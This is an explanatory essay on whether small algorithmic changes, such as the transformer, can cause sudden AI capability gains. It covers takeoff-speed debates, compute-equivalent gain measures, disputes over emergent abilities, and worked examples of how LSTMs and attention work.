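# Small Algorithmic Changes and Large Capability Gains in Machine Learning

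## Why small algorithmic changes matter to forecasts of AI

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at a task by adjusting themselves to data, instead of following rules written by a programmer as older programs did. These systems improve when developers use more computing power and data, and when researchers find better algorithms, which are procedures for learning or for producing answers. Most algorithmic improvements are modest, but a few that take a page or less to describe came shortly before large gains in what AI systems could do. Those few bear on a question that forecasters have argued over since at least 2008, which is whether one short idea can greatly improve AI in a short time or whether gains come from more computing power and data and many modest steps.

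Whether small algorithmic changes can produce large capability gains affects how much warning the world would get before very powerful AI. If progress needs ever larger computers and a long run of small improvements, spending and test scores should show a very powerful system coming years ahead. If one idea can produce most of the gain, a small group might find it with little notice. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the extreme form of this second possibility in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes concedes that most of his colleagues now consider this scenario somewhere between extremely unlikely and already refuted, but he defends a version of it. He guesses that once a new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence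 would take zero to thirty more person-years of research, and he contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. He holds this view mainly because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core.

### The argument from chimpanzees

The best-known argument that a small change could have such an effect comes from biology. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, and the two genomes differ at only about one in a hundred of the DNA letters that line up between them, yet the difference in ability is enormous. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo summarizes the argument: humans became much more capable within a few million years, which is very fast compared with earlier evolution, so AI systems may at some point do the same. He finds this intuitively compelling, but examining it made him only slightly more inclined to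 expect a very fast rise in AI capabilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has pressed the argument hardest, notably in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his exchanges with a critic. He argues that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. Chimpanzee genes were selected for solving a chimpanzee's problems, and neither chimpanzee nor human ancestry included selection for metallurgy or nuclear physics. Yet human brains, which evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear plant. There must then be some way to gain a great many abilities at once by adding a few genes to a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky infers that among possible designs for a mind there are places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

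Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic" rather than an effect of scale, although a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He reasons that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner. He also notes that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better algorithms had only let brains do the same thinking with less energy, brains should have shrunk. Because they grew, he concludes that better algorithms must have increased the benefit of additional brain tissue.

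This is an inference from how long evolution took, and it doesn't measure how much of the gap came from better algorithms and how much from size. Yudkowsky himself says we can learn very little quantitatively from the brain-size figures. In a review of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the essayist Scott Alexander notes that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also multiplied the number of neurons by about four, with unremarkable results. A reader could conclude either that the human step had some extra ingredient or that size alone crossed a threshold.

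Paul Christiano, the critic in the 2021 transcript, researches how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that AI will probably arrive gradually, because people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of a thing before they work out how to build the thing itself. The gap between chimpanzees and humans looks like a counterexample. Christiano replies that selection among chimpanzees did not favour making technology or doing science, except perhaps by accident. He therefore finds it plausible that a few simple changes, which evolution was under no pressure to find, could make a chimpanzee a far better inventor. Engineers aim directly for usefulness, so they should collect easy gains as they appear, and usefulness should improve much more smoothly. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years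 but forgets to set up a sales department. Its revenue leaps when it finally hires salespeople, but only because it had neglected something obvious for so long.

In his reply, Yudkowsky grants that general ability should rise at least somewhat differently when designers aim for it, but he denies that this makes the rise smooth. He argues that evolution working under other conditions shows only that AI might go differently, and that the human case still proves that a small modification can produce designs with very wide abilities. Christiano can accept that last point, since his own answer allows for simple changes. The remaining dispute is narrower than the analogy suggests. According to a commenter on the forum post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, simple changes probably existed, and the question is whether we should expect human researchers to miss them.

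Other writers doubt that forecasts should rely much on the comparison. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Alexander tries converting evolutionary time into research time, and finds that seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to about one year of AI research since the mid-1950s. He calls this conversion forced, and by the end of his review Christiano has persuaded him not to rely heavily on the comparison with chimpanzees.

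The history of machine learning offers a better test than human evolution, which happened only once. Nobody can rerun evolution with one gene left out, but researchers can train the same system with and without a given change and record the cost and the date. They have also been deliberately looking for useful changes, a condition Christiano finds missing in the chimpanzee case. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional at the board game Go in 2016, as a system that added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go-playing ability.

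### How a language model learns

An invented example can introduce the terms needed to follow that history. Suppose a company wants a program that helps cooks. It starts with a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions that turns one set of numbers into another. The input numbers represent a piece of text, such as "Bring the water to a", and the output numbers are probabilities for each word that might come next. The network multiplies by adjustable numbers called parameters, and this one has a billion of them. The parameters are random at first, so the network's guesses are too.

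Training changes the parameters little by little. The company feeds the network a large collection of text and compares the network's prediction at every word with the word that follows. The error is called the loss, and lower is better. For a single word, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word. If the right word is "boil" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it falls to about 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero. Backpropagation works out which direction each parameter should move to reduce the loss, and gradient descent then moves each one a small step in that direction. The company repeats this over the whole collection.

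Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with a billion parameters trained on ten billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest training runs today use more than a million times as much.

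A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many such runs, for how the loss falls as compute, data and model size grow. A simple version has the form

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and L₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from the fit. Suppose that b is 0.1 for the cookery model. Ten times the compute then leaves about 79% of the removable loss, a cut of roughly a fifth. Halving the removable loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. Scale works on this picture, and it is expensive. The same arithmetic shows why a short idea can matter so much: a change that cut the removable loss by a fifth at no additional cost would be worth a tenfold increase in computing, a factor that researchers call its compute-equivalent gain.

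The next-word training described so far is pretraining, the first phase and usually the largest. It produces a base model, which only continues text. If asked how many eggs a cake for twelve needs, a base model may well respond with another question about cakes, since one question often follows another on a cookery forum. The company therefore does post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. It might hire cooks to write a thousand questions with good answers and train the model on those. It might also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, if a recipe for four takes two eggs and the cook is serving twelve, a program can give one point for "six" and none for anything else, without anyone having to write out the reasoning.

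To find out whether any of this helped, the company needs a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Five hundred problems in kitchen arithmetic would be enough. The benchmark score can improve when the loss does not. For example, training on the cooks' answers may raise the score a good deal while leaving the model no better, or slightly worse, at predicting the next word of an ordinary cookbook.

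### Three ways for a change to be small

People who call an algorithmic change small may mean that it can be described briefly. Gradient descent, backpropagation and the main components of modern language models are small in this sense. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one participant suggests that a paragraph or a page would be enough to describe each. Such ideas can still be hard to find. Another participant remarks that a 30-page guide could convey the core of today's language models, even though they took many years of research to develop.

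A change can also be small because it takes little computing to apply, and a change that is easy to describe may still take a lot. Rearranging the order of the arithmetic in the cookery model's network may take three lines to explain, but the company has to pretrain again from the beginning to benefit, which takes the full 6 × 10^19 FLOP. Training once through the cooks' thousand answers, at 500 tokens each, takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, a twenty-thousandth as much. Some changes need no further training but make each answer take more computing, such as having the model write out its working first.

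In the remaining sense, a change is small if it needs few examples. The thousand answers are small in this sense, and using them also takes little compute. Reinforcement learning can need just as few examples but far more compute. If the company starts with a thousand problems and has the model attempt each one ten thousand times, at a thousand tokens per attempt, the model writes ten billion tokens, as many as it read in pretraining.

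These distinctions matter to forecasts because different people can use different kinds of small change. A short idea that works only in an enormous training run is of little use to a team without enormous computers. Cheap post-training is open to far more people, but only if they can get a base model that someone has already paid a large sum to train. The most sudden scenarios involve a person with a brilliant page of notes and an ordinary computer. That person needs a change that is short and cheap and does not depend on an expensive model that someone else trained.

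Four changes appear again and again in the dispute:

- The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a design for neural networks in which each word of a text can draw directly on the other words.
- Instruction tuning is post-training on requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question where a base model might merely continue it.
- Chain-of-thought prompting gets a trained model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer.
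- Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for reaching correct answers to problems that a program can check, and leaves the model to work out the steps.

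## Measuring how large and how sudden a gain is

The four changes improve different things. The transformer lowers pretraining loss, while chain-of-thought prompting doesn't change the loss but raises scores on multi-step problems. No rule converts a lower loss into points on a mathematics test, so researchers express both gains as equivalent increases in training compute. Suddenness has to be measured separately, because a gain equivalent to ten times the compute may come from one paper or from years of small adjustments.

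### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance on a benchmark before and after applying the technique. Then they estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the improved score. The gain is C′/C. In their example, a model with the technique does as well as a model without it that had five times the training compute, so the gain is 5. Both models must use their compute as efficiently as possible, since an inefficient comparison model would make the technique look better than it is.

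Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could rarely find C′ exactly. Often the published results showed only that a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer is a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had about twenty times the training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. On question answering, the larger model that Toolformer beat had only about seven times Toolformer's compute, so that result supports only a gain of at least 7.

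A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the benchmark and family of models on which it was measured. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful as five times the compute, because additional pretraining tends to improve many abilities at once, while a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic. The gain cannot be calculated if the old method levels off below the new method's score, because no amount of compute would close the gap.

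### Gains that change with scale

Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the original experiment and left open how it would change in larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single number with a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(10^20) is 4, the new method can match an old-method run of 10^20 FLOP with a quarter of the compute.

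Two scaling laws are enough to work out f. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. Here a and b are constants, and α and β are the exponents. The loss that no training removes is the same for both methods, so it drops out. Setting the new method's loss at C/f equal to the old method's loss at C gives

b·(C/f)^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

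f^β = (a/b)·C^(β−α)

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is a constant, (a/b)^(1/β). The new method then saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If β is larger than α, the saving grows with scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, illustrates the difference with a graph of capability against compute, where a constant gain shifts the curve sideways and a scale-dependent gain also makes it steeper.

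As an invented example, suppose α is 0.08, β is 0.10 and b is twice a, so that the new method starts with a handicap. The power of C is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The gain is almost exactly 1 at 10^15 FLOP, where the two methods are level, and rises to 3.9 at 10^18 FLOP, 9.8 at 10^20 and 62 at 10^24. Below 10^15 FLOP the new method is worse than the old one, so a researcher with a small computer would reasonably discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms lower performance in small experiments and improve it in large ones, in which case limits on compute would also limit what researchers can discover.

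The two definitions agree when the gain is constant but not when it depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues start from the compute of an old-method run and ask how little the new method would need to match it, while Davidson and colleagues start from the compute of the improved model and ask how much the old method would need. For the invented methods at 10^20 FLOP, the first calculation gives a gain of 9.8 and the second gives about 17. Both figures are valid, so anyone comparing published gains has to know which calculation produced them.

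Extrapolation is a more serious problem, because the effect of a small error in an exponent grows with the distance extrapolated. If β in the example were 0.095 instead of 0.10, the gain would grow about sixfold instead of tenfold over a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Most of the evidence for scale-dependent gains comes from the change to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models and then projected to much larger ones. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of their results, called this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The formula is sound, but it describes large runs only if the fitted exponents still hold there.

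### The choice of baseline

Scale-dependent gains make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose nobody discovers a new algorithm for five years after the invented methods appear, while the largest training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues take from earlier estimates for notable models. The new method's gain over the old one at those budgets would still rise by a factor of 4.1^0.2 each year, or about 33%. Someone who compared each year's models with the old method would conclude that algorithms were improving rapidly, even though they had not changed.

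Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with real types of network. They consider a series of modern transformers whose compute grows every year while their design stays the same. Each has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. The compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, grows by about 63% a year. The gain over a dense transformer, which uses the whole network for every word, stays constant at a factor of about 2.

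The 63% is approximate. Putting their fitted exponents into the formula above gives about 48% a year, or 73% starting from the new method's compute, as Davidson and colleagues do. The contrast with zero holds for any of these figures. A long record of gains over an old baseline therefore does not by itself show that researchers are still improving on current models, because those gains can keep growing as long as compute grows.

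### Converting a gain into years

A gain can also be expressed as the time that growth in compute would have taken to deliver the same improvement:

years of scaling = log(gain) / log(annual growth in compute)

With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a twofold gain is worth about half a year of scaling, a tenfold gain about 1.6 years, and a hundredfold gain about 3.3 years. If the gain depends on scale, so does the equivalent number of years. The invented method is worth 1.6 years of scaling at 10^20 FLOP and 2.9 years at 10^24 FLOP.

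The conversion compares a change with growth in compute alone, but algorithms were also improving over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2.83 a year between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying that rate by the growth in compute gives an overall improvement of about 11.6-fold a year, at which a tenfold gain is worth only eleven months. The 1.6-year figure is the right one for comparing a change with buying more computers, while the eleven-month figure comes closer to measuring how far ahead of schedule the change would put a developer.

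AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also set out to measure how far ahead of schedule advances came, for technologies in general. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at ships, bridges, explosives, chess programs and other cases to see how often progress jumps. The researchers choose a metric and work out its rate of progress from past values. For each new record, they calculate how many years of progress it represents at that rate, then subtract the years that had actually passed since the last data point. In their example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

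Because the method described by AI Impacts (2019) subtracts the elapsed time, it does not count catching up with a trend as a discontinuity, even if nothing improves for a century and then all the expected progress comes at once. Researchers call a discontinuity substantial at ten years and large at a hundred. They call it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from any reasonable continuation of it.

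The assumed shape of a trend can create or remove a jump. If growth is assumed to be linear or exponential, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. On a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one, it shows none above ten years. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them. It had picked trends that already looked discontinuous, so this share is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how often technology jumps. Nuclear weapons were among the extreme cases, with a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 had no discontinuity above ten years.

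AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, which scans an image for the same small patterns at every position, won the 2012 ImageNet competition for labelling pictures. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress using the raw error rate, four years using its logarithm, and six years using its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two measures because it expects that reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%.

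All three figures fall below the ten-year threshold. They are weak evidence either way, because the competition had run for only two years before AlexNet and two points are not enough to show the shape of a trend. The threshold is also very demanding for a field that moves as fast as AI. If the trend consisted only of compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a change would need a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.3 million-fold to put the field ten years ahead. A much smaller gain could still leave governments and competitors with little time to respond.

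### Jumps that come from the metric

AlexNet's discontinuity doubled when the researchers changed how they expressed the same error rate. The choice of metric has caused a much larger dispute over language models, whose scores on some tests seem to jump as the models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of score against compute, the score stays near chance over a long range and then rises well above it.

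One example is an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero through several tenfold increases in training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. In another test, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown one solved example. Its developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. But more compute was enough, since Google's later PaLM model beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

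On 14 tasks, a smaller PaLM model scored above chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and details of the network design as possible reasons. The same ability can therefore appear at different scales in different models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness comes mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If errors in different digits are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^5 and gets 5(1 − p) digits wrong on average. The values below show how both measures change as p improves in equal steps. They are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in the paper's model.

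| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by exactly one at each step, while the proportion of fully correct answers barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Longer answers make the rise even steeper. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that answers 0.2% of questions correctly will usually score zero on a hundred questions and appear to lack the ability.

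Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. The usual scoring gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and nothing otherwise, so a model that slowly becomes more confident in the right option gets no credit until that option overtakes the others. The Brier score avoids this by using the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so it improves gradually as the probabilities do.

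Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on GPT-3 and its successors with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement was smooth rather than sudden. With a much larger set of test questions, even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. Many of the reported emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and more than 92% of those cases appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. For LaMDA, switching from the multiple-choice rule to the Brier score removed the jumps. By choosing a harsh enough metric, they also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

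Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation in 2022. They accepted that exact-match scoring can hide steady improvement, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was falling in small models whose scores had not improved. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because emergence also appeared on classification tasks, where a model picks one of a few labels and there is no partial credit. The multiple-choice argument largely answers that objection. It does not address another of their points, which is that knowing the loss falls smoothly did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise.

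*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability that jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but improves continuously under a finer measure should still count as emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mathematical form of a metric cannot settle this, because it also matters what the metric shows about mastery of the task. An accountant cannot use a sum with one wrong digit, so for an accountant the ability to add does arrive quickly. Someone who wants advance warning of that ability would do better to track the accuracy of individual digits.

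*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of pass-or-fail metrics and uses continuous measurements inside the network instead, but it still reports discontinuous behaviour. Its models were small, so the result is limited evidence about the systems people use.

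*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, is a more direct challenge. They used two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions to test models at intermediate points in training, and compared accuracy with the Brier score and with the probability the model assigned to the right answer. All three measures began to improve markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Du and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics do not remove the threshold. They propose defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as an ability that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss but present in models with lower loss.

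If they are right, an algorithmic change can produce an ability abruptly without being unusually large. Suppose that a developer's models are just short of the threshold and a new method improves them as much as tripling the compute would. The loss falls modestly, the models cross the threshold, and the benchmark score climbs. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, models trained with the old method would have crossed it less than ten months later.

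## The transformer

Before 2017, most neural networks that translated or generated text were recurrent, meaning they processed a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Some also had a component called attention that gave them direct access to earlier words. The transformer kept attention and discarded recurrence. Researchers have since estimated that the gain from this change was equivalent to multiplying training compute by anywhere from about seven to several hundred.

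### How an LSTM reads text

A recurrent network stores its running summary as a list of numbers called the hidden state. If x_t is the list of numbers that represents word t, and h_(t−1) is the hidden state after the previous word, the update is

h_t = F(x_t, h_(t−1))

where F is a small network with the same parameters at every word. In the simplest designs each update largely overwrites the one before, so early words soon fade.

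The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, protects older information by adding a second list, the cell state c. In its standard form it takes four steps at each word:

1. It computes three gates from x_t and h_(t−1). These are numbers between 0 and 1 called the forget gate, the input gate and the output gate.
2. From the same inputs it computes a candidate value g, which is new information it might store.
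3. It updates the cell state: c_t = forget × c_(t−1) + input × g.
4. It computes the new hidden state: h_t = output × tanh(c_t), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose one number in the cookery model's cell state records whether the recipe contains egg, and its value is 0.9. At the next word the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate is 0.1 and the candidate is −0.5. The new value is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.805. If the forget gate stays at 0.95, only about 8% of the original value survives after 50 words. Training can push the gate closer to 1 for facts that matter later, but the cell state has a fixed size, so a long recipe has to fit into the same list of numbers as a short one.

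The LSTM also makes poor use of modern chips. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, but an LSTM cannot start on word 500 until it has finished word 499. Developers can process many texts in parallel, but long texts soon fill the memory.

### Attention before the transformer

The fixed size of the summary caused particular trouble in translation. The neural translators of 2014 used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and a second network, the decoder, to write the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single list was a bottleneck, so they gave the decoder access to the encoder's hidden state at every source word. Before each output word, a small network scores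 how relevant each source word is. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score k) over all words k

The decoder uses the average of the hidden states, weighted by these weights. This method, called attention, lets the decoder draw mostly on "Area" in "European Economic Area" when it writes the French "zone".

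Bahdanau and colleagues trained English-to-French translators with and without attention on the same 348 million words. Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, on a 0 to 100 scale that measures how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. Without attention, quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer, while the better attention model showed no decline even at 50 words or more. After longer training, that model reached 28.5, still below the 33.3 of Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase. On sentences containing only words in its vocabulary, it scored slightly higher than Moses.

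A year later, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, gained 5.0 BLEU points by adding attention to English–German systems that already used other standard improvements. Attention had now added five to nine points in two separate studies, both of which kept the recurrent networks.

### How self-attention works

In those translators, the decoder attended to words in the other language. In self-attention, each word draws on the other words in the same text. Researchers were already using self-attention by 2016 for tasks such as reading comprehension, usually alongside recurrence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a translator that connected words using attention alone.

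For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers by multiplying the word's representation by three tables of parameters. The query describes what information would be useful at this position. The key describes what kind of information the position contains, and the value is the information that the network passes on. The network compares one word's query with every word's key by taking a dot product, which means multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results. A high dot product means a good match. The full formula is

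Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the words, QKᵀ holds every query's dot product with every key, and d is the length of a key.

Suppose the cookery model has read the three words "Onions? Fry them" and is about to predict the next word. To do so, it has to connect "them" with the onions. In this invented example, each query, key and value consists of two numbers, and the query for "them" is (2, 1).

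| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| onions | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
| fry | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| them | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (1, 1) |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives about (7.5, 1.1), close to the value for "onions". The representation of "them" now contains information about onions that later layers can use to raise the probability of "until golden".

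The network does this calculation for all three words at the same time, since no word's result depends on another's. When the task is to predict the next word, the network must not use later words, because they contain the answer. It sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. "Onions" then attends only to itself, and "fry" attends to itself and "onions".

Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because long keys produce large dot products. Without the division, softmax would give almost all the weight to one word, and gradient descent would barely adjust the model. They say their method is otherwise identical to an existing form of attention. They also run eight attention calculations, or heads, side by side in each layer, using shorter lists in each head so that the total computation stays about the same. Different heads can track different relationships between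 words. After attention, a small two-step network processes each word separately.

Self-attention by itself doesn't depend on word order, so each word would get the same result in "fry onions" and "onions fry". The LSTM captured order by reading words in sequence. The transformer instead adds a pattern of numbers to each word, determined by the word's position.

Much of the rest of the transformer already existed. The encoder and decoder came from earlier translation systems. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, came from image recognition, and layer normalization, which keeps numbers in a manageable range, dates from 2016. The idea was simple, but making it work took a good deal of engineering, and details mattered. In tests on English to German translation, the standard model scored 25.8 BLEU on a development set. The score fell by 0.9 points with one attention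 head instead of eight, and by 1.2 without dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. According to a note on the paper's first page, one author tuned and evaluated "countless model variants".

Computation in a self-attention layer grows with n²d, where n is the number of words and d is now the size of each word's representation, while in a recurrent layer it grows with nd². With d at 512, self-attention takes about a tenth of the computation of a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-word document. At either length, self-attention needs a fixed number of sequential steps, while the recurrent layer needs one for every word.

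### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested a base model and a larger one on standard English–German and English–French translation tasks. The table lists their results alongside those of the strongest earlier systems. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models, so its training compute is the total for all of them.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
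|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent translator | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional translator | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Mixture-of-experts translator | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

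The big transformer trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier English–German result by two BLEU points. It used slightly more compute than the mixture-of-experts translator, the best earlier single model, so its advantage on that pair was mainly in quality. On English to French, it used about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single model. The base model took little compute to train and did very well on German, but it scored below every listed rival on French. The paper's abstract and table give the big model's French score as 41.8, while its text gives 41.0. The lower score would still beat every earlier single model but not the best ensembles.

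The transformer's gains in translation quality look like a continuation of the existing trend. Between 2016 and early 2017 the best single-model score for English to French rose from 39.2 to 40.56, and the transformer added another 1.2 points. For German it added 2.4 points, after a rise of 1.4 over a similar period. Adding attention had produced larger gains in 2014 and 2015, although scores are easier to raise from a low base. The transformer stood out more for how little training it needed to reach its scores.

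### From translation to GPT-3

The transformer spread from translation to general language models within about a year. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT, which used the transformer's decoder half and had about 117 million parameters. OpenAI pretrained it on books to predict the next word and then trained it further for each task. Google followed in October 2018 with BERT, which used the encoder half and learned to fill in words hidden from its input. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than ten thousand times as much as the big translation model.

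Three years passed between the June 2017 translation paper that introduced the transformer and GPT-3, which could write passable essays. Most of that time went into making transformers larger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attribute about 93% of the improvement in next-word prediction between an early transformer language model of 2018 and GPT-3 to more parameters and more data. GPT-3 came six years after the attention mechanism of 2014.

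Ho and colleagues also fitted separate rates of algorithmic progress before and after each of several years from 2016 to 2020, to test whether the pace had changed. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017, but the other dates usually showed only marginal differences. They do not regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they warn that their data may not be enough to detect a weaker one.

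### Comparing LSTMs and transformers at several sizes

To measure how the gain changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. They also trained an early-style transformer, reversing four improvements made after 2017, to separate the effect of the original idea from that of later refinements.

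The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, strongly affects results, so they tuned it separately for each type of network. They tried eight rates at each of eleven model sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula linking the best rate to model size. They trained each full model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that training wouldn't stop before the model reached its best loss for its compute. They then kept the lowest loss any model reached at each level of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOP. They subtracted 1.9, which they took as the loss that no training removes, and fitted a power law to the remainder.

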